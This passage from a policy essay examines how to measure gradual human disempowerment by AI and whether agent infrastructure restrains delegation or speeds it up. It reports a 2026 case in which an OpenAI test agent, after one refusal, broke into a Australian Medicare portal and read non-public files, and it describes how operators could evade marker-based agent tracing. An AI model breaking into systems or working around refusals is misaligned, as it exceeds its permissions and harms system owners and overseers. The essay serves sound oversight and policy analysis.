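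Compute accounting is the weakest source. It can estimate how much work AI does across a country but not how important that work is, since a company's two hundred largest investment decisions might take less computing than one morning of customer service. Agent logs are more promising because they can record who asked for an action, what the agent did and whether a person approved it. But the logs belong to many companies and would need a common format before anyone could add them up.

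Some measures would be hard to interpret even with perfect data. Tax codes were too complex for most citizens long before AI, and an AI system that explains them might increase people's influence. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests comparing how long people and AI take to reach a decision, but that gap widens whenever AI gets faster, even if a person still decides. It also suggests counting how often people challenge AI recommendations, but fewer challenges could mean that officials have given up or that the recommendations have improved.

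### Telling assistance from lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues recognise that it may be hard to tell whether AI adds to people's influence or displaces it. An AI system that drafts a letter for a disabled tenant may get her a repair she could never have got alone. If a similar system drafts every letter from tenants and landlords and then settles their disputes, its log entries may look much the same as the first system's.

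*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the result is not already certain. By this definition the tenant gained control, because she chose the goal and achieved it. The paper adds that people can have control at one level and not at another. A mayor who signs every letter but takes all her priorities from an AI system has given up far more control than one who stops writing letters but still decides what the city builds.

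*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement, and an inspector could look for all three.

The distinction is also hard to capture in a mathematical measure of power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets four requirements for such a measure. It should not depend on guesses about people's goals, should count steering but not luck, should have meaningful values at zero and one, and should support an index of how much power someone has lost.

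One measure, called POWER, averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. It gives a high score to a person who receives rewards whatever they do, such as a citizen with a generous income from AI taxes and no say over anything. Another, called empowerment, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. It excludes effects due to chance but doesn't account for whether the person wants any of the available futures, so someone who could decorate a room in a thousand ways but never leave it would score well.

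A practical alternative is to change something and observe the effect, because logs of how often officials overturn an AI's recommendations don't show what share of its mistakes they catch. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations a month in a benefits office. Officials overturn 500 a month in the first year and 100 a month two years later, all correctly. If the AI's mistakes fell from 600 a month to 120, officials caught 83% of them in both years. If it still makes 600, they now catch only 17%.

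An inspector could tell them apart by inserting 100 recommendations known to be wrong, counting how many the officials caught, and stopping the rest before they affected anyone. This only tests whether officials notice errors. To test whether elected politicians can still steer the office, the inspector could wait until they set a new priority, such as faster decisions for carers, and measure whether carers' waiting times fall. To test for dependence on the AI, the office could switch it off for a week and measure how much work staff can still do.

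Poor results in the last test would be worrying if nobody could replace the supplier or change the system's goals. They wouldn't always be a bad sign, since most offices would also struggle without electricity. Tests like these come closer to measuring influence than any count of delegated tasks, but they cover one institution at a time and need its cooperation.

### What the figures on delegation measure

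Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on how people use AI. Its Economic Index separates conversations in which people hand Claude a whole task (automation) from those in which they work with it or learn from it (augmentation). In August 2025, about 49% of conversations were automation and 47% were augmentation. By November, augmentation was ahead again, at 52% to 45%. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, about 77% of use in August was automation.

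These percentages describe the style of a conversation, not how much influence the user loses. Someone who has Claude translate a menu loses no meaningful influence, but someone who spends an hour discussing whether to leave a marriage may come away with Claude's goals in place of their own, and the index would record that conversation as augmentation.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

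The programmers seem to have moved from approving each of the agent's steps to watching and intervening when something looked wrong. Counting only approvals would suggest that people were losing control, but counting only interruptions would suggest the opposite. Neither count shows whether the programmers could still have built what they wanted if the agent had gone wrong.

The R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring who is in charge. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so an outsider would want people to check a sample. Humans also supervised the work. If researchers still choose the problems and can reject the results, Claude could lead most of the work without displacing their influence, but the index would be the same if they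 had stopped rejecting results.

Adoption in the wider economy has been slower. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. This measure doesn't distinguish firms that use AI to correct spelling from firms that let it set prices and choose staff.

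The figures show that people are handing more work to AI, very quickly at one AI company and more slowly elsewhere. To learn whether people are also losing influence, researchers would have to follow the same organisations over several years and test whether customers, staff and elected officials can still change what those organisations do.

### Whether people would resist

The scenario assumes that people mostly let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. Societies also contain feedback that slows change, because people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks resistance could be stronger this time, since many of the threatened workers are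 highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Lay-offs may provoke resistance as long as the public blames AI for them, even if AI was not the cause.

Jedlička also doubts that countries would all follow the same path. The European Union traditionally protects workers, China's Communist Party controls its companies tightly, and the United States regulates lightly. People might also split, with those whose livelihoods depend on AI defending it against those it has displaced. Fear of advanced AI could itself change the outcome if it led to restrictions before anyone had built the technology. He calls such a rupture a social singularity.

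This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth, worldwide decline, but a weaker one to the mechanism itself. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts is often short-lived. They also had bargaining power because factory owners still needed workers, and AI would remove that power. In the earlier example, a general strike is a serious threat when it costs the government 35% of its revenue, but much less of one at 5%. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to strengthen the security services. Resistance therefore has the best chance if it comes early.

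Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment and that a suppressed revolt could entrench the existing order, but he does not estimate how likely any path is. The original argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* has a similar weakness. A LessWrong commenter wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, though they gave the paper some credit for its material on oil states.

### Whether slow adoption keeps people in control

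Others expect AI to spread much as electricity did. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, building products on it, early use of those products, and the longer period in which organisations adapt. He sees a big gap between a capable model and a useful product. In the essay behind the slides, he and Sayash Kapoor expect that adoption will take decades and that a growing share of human work will be directing and checking AI.

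The figures for American firms fit this view better than Anthropic's figure does. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. Gradual disempowerment is slow by definition, so slow adoption delays it but does not rule it out. The disagreement is about the supervising jobs. If people remain better at checking AI, or more trusted to do it, the new jobs preserve their influence. If AI becomes the cheaper supervisor, competition will push people out of those jobs too, unless laws require a human supervisor and give that person enough time and authority to refuse.

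### Owners and voters who no longer work

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, arguing that people who lose their wages will still own companies, land and shares, and that AI could invest on their behalf. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax the income and give it to people. Human customers would still decide which culture sells. Presidents and chief executives would keep their formal powers and could ask a truthful AI to warn them of danger. On this view, power would probably become concentrated in a small group of people.

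Most people can lose a great deal of economic influence even if no income goes to AI. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and capital the other 40%. The richest tenth receives 30% of the wages and 70% of the capital income, or 46% of the total. If wages disappear and the ownership of capital stays the same, the richest tenth's share rises to 70%, and everyone else's falls from 54% to 30%.

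Kulveit and colleagues discuss a reply by Beren Millidge, the 2025 essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Owners who can't follow what AI does with their property have to trust it, and their control may become nominal. Similarly, landed aristocrats were still rich when industrialization began but gradually lost power to the people who ran the new economy. The comparison isn't exact, because those people had ambitions of their own, while a well-aligned AI manager would try to serve the owner.

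The notes also present the most convincing version of the argument their author could build, in which AI is only moderately well aligned. In this scenario, hundreds of firms compete to sell AI that gives its users an advantage over other people. Many customers prefer products that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify using these products. People who refuse on principle own less of the economy each year. The author found this more convincing than expected and thinks it is worth considering, but is not persuaded that it is plausible. After a couple of days' work, the author also guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

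The notes also include an argument that handing decisions to AI is not necessarily bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might achieve their goals better than they could. This argument is compatible with Chin and colleagues' definition as long as people can still set new goals, but it fails if they can no longer take the decisions back.

Votes may be the best protection for people who own little. Retired people no longer work, but politicians court them because they turn out to vote. They are safer than they would be in a fully automated economy, however, because most voters hope to retire one day and governments still need the voters who work. A vote also only helps if officials carry out the result, so this protection still depends on the state.

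### Models that assume decline

Sahoo simulates how institutions lose the capacity to challenge AI, but the timeline depends on the assumed rates of decline. The simulation assumes that this capacity shrinks by 8% a year where AI makes all the decisions and by a further 9% where people stop using their skills. At those rates, the decline becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. With lower rates it takes 40 to 50 years, and with higher ones 8 to 12.

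The main result follows directly from the assumptions. At a loss of 17% a year, capacity halves in under four years, and at 5% it takes more than thirteen. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can stay level or fall but never recover. The model illustrates how quickly a steady loss adds up, but it provides no evidence on whether the loss is happening.

Sahoo's check against American budgets doesn't help, because Sahoo puts spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and describes this as about 86% of all federal spending, when the federal government spent more than $2 trillion that year. The estimates of how many extra years various policies would provide depend on the same assumed rates, so they shouldn't influence a decision about a tool.

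### How far visibility would get

None of the four kinds of tool currently detects gradual disempowerment. Detecting it requires measuring people's ability to change what powerful institutions do, but most available data measure how much work people delegate. Delegation is a poor proxy because it can raise or lower people's influence. Measures of delegation would also be easy to manipulate. For example, a company could report that a person approves every decision, even if that person has only nine seconds for each.

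Audits and agent logs could be used to measure the first grade within particular institutions, if outsiders were allowed to plant errors, follow changes in priorities and publish the results. Courts, benefits offices and large employers would be sensible places to start. Measuring it nationally would require many such tests, repeated for years. The tests need to begin soon because detecting a decline requires an earlier measurement for comparison.

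Measuring the loss of human influence wouldn't remove the pressure to automate. Insurers could all know that patients were losing influence and still have to match their rivals' costs. There is also no agreed limit on how much a society may delegate to AI, so a regulator would have nothing to enforce. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the problem until it emerges, when people will understand it better. That is reasonable only if somebody is measuring influence by then, and if voters and workers learn they are losing it while a strike or an election can still force a change.

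## Whether agent infrastructure restrains delegation or speeds it up

Many of the logs that could reveal a loss of human influence would come from agent infrastructure. But that infrastructure also makes agents safer to use, and firms hand over more work to agents they trust. Chan and colleagues count this as a benefit. If people can tie an agent's actions to its user, they can hold that user accountable, which removes one barrier to adoption. For anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, the extra adoption is also a drawback.

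### How the components work

Chan and colleagues give agent infrastructure three functions: attributing actions to someone, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm.

Attribution starts with identity binding, in which a service confirms who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity from the public and release it only for a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. People would still lose some anonymity, which could discourage whistleblowers.

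Certification adds claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without approval, and whether it deletes confidential data. Somebody has to check these claims. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. An agent ID would carry the certificates and identify one running copy of an agent and any helpers that copy creates.

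A digital service could shape its interactions with agents by opening an agent channel, a separate entrance for them. A bank could close this channel during an attack and keep serving people through its ordinary website. It could attract agents to the channel by allowing faster requests there. Attracting them may be urgent, because agents that learn to use human websites well will have less reason to use the channel. An oversight layer works inside the organisation that uses the agent, where it watches for risky actions and lets a person reject them.

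Commitment devices let agents make promises that others can rely on. With escrow, a buyer's agent deposits the payment with a third party, which releases it when the goods arrive. An assurance contract binds each party only if enough others join, so agents could jointly fund a project that none would fund alone. Software can enforce these contracts when their conditions are digital, but it needs a reliable source of information to check physical conditions, such as the state of a building.

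An incident reporting system lets people and agents report harm to someone who can respond. A company that runs an agent may never see what the agent's messages do to others, and no outside company monitors an agent that someone runs on their own computer. Reports from those affected could fill both gaps, although attackers could flood the system with false ones.

Rollback undoes an agent's action, as when a bank reverses a mistaken payment or a platform withdraws a malicious message before other agents read it. It can't undo a physical injury. Chan and colleagues also warn of moral hazard, because developers and users have less reason to watch their agents if somebody else will undo the damage. They suggest making users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss.

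Oversight layers and rollback help the first firm that installs them, but agent IDs do little until other parties recognise them. The need for recognition favours companies that already have large networks, and a dominant company could also refuse to recognise its competitors' IDs.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Identity binding works only for agents whose owners take part. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes a way to trace the others. An agent's victim can see what the agent did but not who runs it. The company that hosts the underlying model has each customer's account records but doesn't know which of its millions of sessions caused the harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two companies'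 investigations converged.

In the proposed method, an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a support message. The agent normally passes the code to its model, so the code enters the hosting company's logs. The authorised body notes the time and asks the company to search for the code among the sessions active at that moment. The company runs the search internally and can then warn or suspend the account holder.

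Exact codes worked almost perfectly when they reached the model, but ordinary software sometimes strips them out or summarises the text around them. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a habit of speech. They planted five of these traits and counted a match if a detector found at least three in a conversation, or four in the other two settings. The table shows the results when nobody tried to evade detection.

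| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even at its lowest error rate, if 10,000 conversations were active at the right moment, the detector would wrongly match about 150 of them alongside the one it was looking for. Planting nine traits and requiring six would reduce the false matches to about 20, but would find only 79% of marked conversations. A match can give an investigator a lead, but it is nowhere near enough evidence to punish somebody.

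Chocron and colleagues ran these tests on synthetic conversations, stored web pages and practice hacking challenges, not on a hosting company's live service. Operators who know the method can weaken tracing, in some settings severely, by rewriting what their agents read, but this also tends to make the agents worse at their work. The method doesn't cover agents that run on their owners' hardware.

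### What companies already use

Companies have adopted the technical parts of agent infrastructure faster than the legal ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes what was available by November 2026. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents from different organisations communicate. OAuth 2.1 and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID help a service check which agent it is dealing with and what that agent may access. In September, NVIDIA launched a platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine one that tries to leave.

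These systems can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave it permission had the authority to do so. Blycha and colleagues promote a legal registry they designed, so they have an interest in finding such a gap. But Chan and colleagues, who have no registry to promote, also say that identity binding does not settle who should pay for an agent's actions.

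### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending in an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions, and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

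The Australian prime minister's office learned of the breach about three months later. The next table divides the delay into stages and lists some measures that could have shortened each.

| Stage | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 18 June (19 June in Australia) to its discovery by OpenAI on 11 August | 54 | An oversight layer on test agents, and better intrusion detection at the portal |
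| From discovery to OpenAI's email of 10 September | 30 | A duty to send a preliminary report within three days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A staffed contact point for AI incidents |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date of discovery. OpenAI said it spent the next 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs, where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later.

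A three-day reporting rule and a contact point that alerted ministers within a day would have cut the total delay from 93 days to 58. Most of the remaining delay came from not noticing the breach. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and the portal's own defences did not detect it. Prime Minister Albanese said the government would investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

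Attribution would have been of limited help. If the agent had carried an ID, the portal's logs could have linked the agent to OpenAI on the first day, but somebody would still have had to read them. Tracing by markers also starts only after a victim notices something wrong. An agent channel might have given the agent a safe way to request published figures, but an agent that works around one refusal may also work around a channel.

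The breach was an accident caused by poor oversight, and perhaps also by misalignment if the agent knew that it was acting against OpenAI's wishes. It was not a case of gradual disempowerment, because one company could have prevented it by restricting or monitoring one agent. Services Australia had not handed the agent any decisions and did not depend on it, so the agency lost nothing by shutting it out.

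People also kept their power to respond. Ministers released the correspondence after a senator asked for it, and the government set up a taskforce and is planning AI safety legislation for 2027. In November, California sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests its most capable models. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a break-in. For example, Services Australia might use agents to decide Medicare claims and lose the staff who understood the rules, leaving a minister unable to change how the agency deals with patients.

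### Safer decisions and fewer people

Suppose an agent saves a firm $1.50 on each decision, but its mistakes cost an average of $2 more per decision than a person's would. The firm would lose 50 cents a decision by using the agent, so it leaves the decisions to people. It then installs identity checks, which let it turn away fraudulent agents and recover money from other agents' owners, and rollback, which cancels many wrong payments. The extra cost of mistakes falls to an expected 50 cents a decision. The firm now gains $1 a decision by using the agent, so it delegates.

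Its agents make 3,000 decisions an hour. Ten reviewers can each check 30 an hour, at two minutes per decision, so people review 300, or 10%. The tools make each decision safer than it would have been if the same agent had made it without them, but people used to make every decision themselves.

If a reviewer costs $45 an hour, each check costs $1.50, but the average decision now carries only 50 cents of expected loss, so checking more decisions at random would lose money. The ten reviewers keep their jobs only if an oversight layer can pick out the risky cases. If it finds the tenth of decisions that account for half the losses, each of these carries an expected loss of $2.50, and a check can pay for itself. Better rollback would reduce that figure too, and with it the firm's reason to employ reviewers. Chan and colleagues describe this moral hazard, which can arise without anyone being careless.

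*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) gives a formula for how much checking a given level of quality requires. In one example, an agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the work they check, and the firm wants 80% of its finished work to be right. The firm would have to check at least 85% of the agent's output. By the same formula, checking only 10% is enough if the agent is already right about 79% of the time, so reviewing a random tenth of the work adds little more than one percentage point. Reviewers could add more if they saw mostly risky cases.

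Correcting an agent's errors can also hide how often it makes them. Suppose an agent is right 67% of the time, and reviewers check everything and fix 70% of its errors. The finished work is then about 90% right. A manager who judges the agent by the finished work may decide that it needs less supervision, and quality will fall once the reviewers are gone. Azevedo recommends basing trust on the agent's record before correction. This advice follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the paper's wider theory, which has been tested only in simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow.

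### Who pays for the mistakes

Agent infrastructure can also restrain delegation, if it makes firms pay for harm they now impose on others. Suppose the agent's mistakes still cost $2, but the firm bears only $1 because some victims can't find out whose agent harmed them. The firm saves $1.50 and pays $1, so it delegates, even though the mistakes cost more in total than the agent saves. If identity binding lets those victims claim the other $1, the firm will go back to using people.

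Adding rollback could reverse that decision again. If it cut the full loss from $2 to 50 cents, the firm would delegate even while paying all 50 cents. Whether a package of tools restrains delegation therefore depends on how much of the loss the firm previously avoided paying and how much of it the tools prevent.

Blycha and colleagues discuss strict liability, which would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it causes, even without being at fault. They argue that strict liability would impede the use of agents if firms have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They mean this as an argument for infrastructure, but it also implies that infrastructure would allow more delegation.

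Refusing to build the tools would still be a poor way to protect human influence. Some firms will delegate anyway, because they avoid most of the losses or underestimate them. At 3,000 decisions an hour, the agents in the example would cause $6,000 of damage an hour without the tools and $1,500 with them.

### Rules that could keep people involved

Chan and colleagues call agent infrastructure "a platform for policies and norms", and the strongest argument for it is that it could support such rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps". Each limit gives up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more value it gives up, the more firms gain by evading it. Countries that keep such limits could also fall behind those that don't, so the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence. Kulveit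 and colleagues still think the limits may be important steps towards something more lasting.

The mildest rule would measure how much large organisations delegate to agents. They would have to give every agent an ID, record which important decisions it made and whether a person approved them, and report the totals to a statistical agency. Banks could help enforce this by refusing payments from agents without an ID, and inspectors could compare the reports with payment records. Because measuring delegation costs firms little, competition would erode compliance slowly. Firms might split one large decision into many small ones that fall below the reporting threshold, or have someone approve decisions without reading them. The reports would also miss agents that employees use without permission, which Blycha and colleagues believe are present in most organisations.

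Requiring human approval for certain decisions would restrain delegation directly. A law could say that only a person may dismiss a worker, refuse a disability benefit or authorise a drone strike. It would need to give that person enough time, access to the evidence and the authority to say no. Identity binding could attach the approver's signature to each decision. Making unsigned decisions legally void may be the best way to enforce the law, because the worker or claimant would then have a reason to challenge them.

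Firms would have a strong incentive to rush reviews under such a rule. At $45 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $7.50 and a ten-second one about 13 cents, yet both produce the same signature. A firm that reviews properly would pay over $7 more per decision than a competitor that doesn't. Chan and colleagues also note that people tend to ignore warnings that are too frequent and to trust automated systems without checking. Inspectors could plant wrong recommendations to see whether approvers catch them, and a cap on how many cases one person may approve in a day would make rushing less profitable.

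A rule on reversal would have to cover more than individual actions, because rollback can undo a wrong payment but cannot bring back a department that closed five years ago. If the firm in the example had to switch its agents off, its ten reviewers could handle at most 300 of the 3,000 decisions an hour, and probably fewer, since making a decision usually takes longer than checking one. A regulator could require essential services to keep enough trained staff to handle a third of their work without agents, and test this once a year by switching the agents off.

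Even at two minutes a decision, the firm would need 34 people to pass the test. The extra 24 would cost $1,080 an hour, or 36 cents a decision. A competitor without them could charge less until its agents failed, so firms would lobby for a smaller reserve after every year without a failure. The infrastructure can also be hard to abandon. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide, because the internet's routing system did not verify such instructions. Chan and colleagues report that networks have been slow to adopt a safer version.

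Some reversal rules survive competition. American law gives credit card customers the right to dispute fraudulent charges, and no card company can undercut the others by withdrawing it. National rules on agents could similarly last in services that must operate inside the country, such as hospitals and courts, but they would be weaker in industries where customers can easily buy from abroad.

The most ambitious proposal would give people AI agents that bargain faithfully for them. Kulveit and colleagues list it among ways to strengthen human influence, not among the limits they call stopgaps, because such agents could keep up with competitors instead of slowing them down. For example, 500 tenants of one landlord could each have an agent that negotiates the rent. Under an assurance contract, each agent could promise to refuse an increase if at least 300 others did the same. The tenants might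 never manage to organise such an agreement themselves.

Agents that negotiate for tenants would need a legal duty of loyalty like a lawyer's, including a ban on payments from the other side. Auditors would have to test them for hidden loyalties, which they can't yet do reliably. Inspectors could pose as tenants and compare the deals different agents get. Poorer tenants would need public funding to have agents as good as their landlords'.

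Competition could lead companies that earn money from advertising to offer these agents free and design them to favour advertisers, even if the agents still obeyed their users. The landlords' agents could also make assurance contracts, and Chan and colleagues warn that agents may cooperate at the expense of people outside their group. Users who never read what their agents agree to would be delegating another decision. Above all, even a good negotiator needs something to bargain with. The tenants can withhold their rent, but citizens whose work and taxes the state no longer needs would have much less to withhold.

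### The grade for agent infrastructure

Agent infrastructure does not yet reach gradual disempowerment. It fails the second question of the test because its logs measure delegation, not influence. In the example, every log could be accurate and every agent identified while people went from making all of the decisions to making a tenth of them. Adding planted errors and switch-off tests could bring it to the first grade within particular organisations.

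Requiring human approval for named decisions is the most likely way to reach the second grade. The rule can specify exactly which decisions it covers, identity binding can supply evidence that outsiders can check, and a court can void decisions that break the rule. A government could start with its own agencies, which face less competition than firms do. The third grade would require the same limits in every country whose firms compete, and Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect some countries to refuse.

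Agent infrastructure works better against accidents like the Medicare breach, where finding and correcting one company is often enough, and that alone makes it worth building. But if a government pays for identity checks and rollback without also deciding which choices must stay with people, it should expect more delegation.
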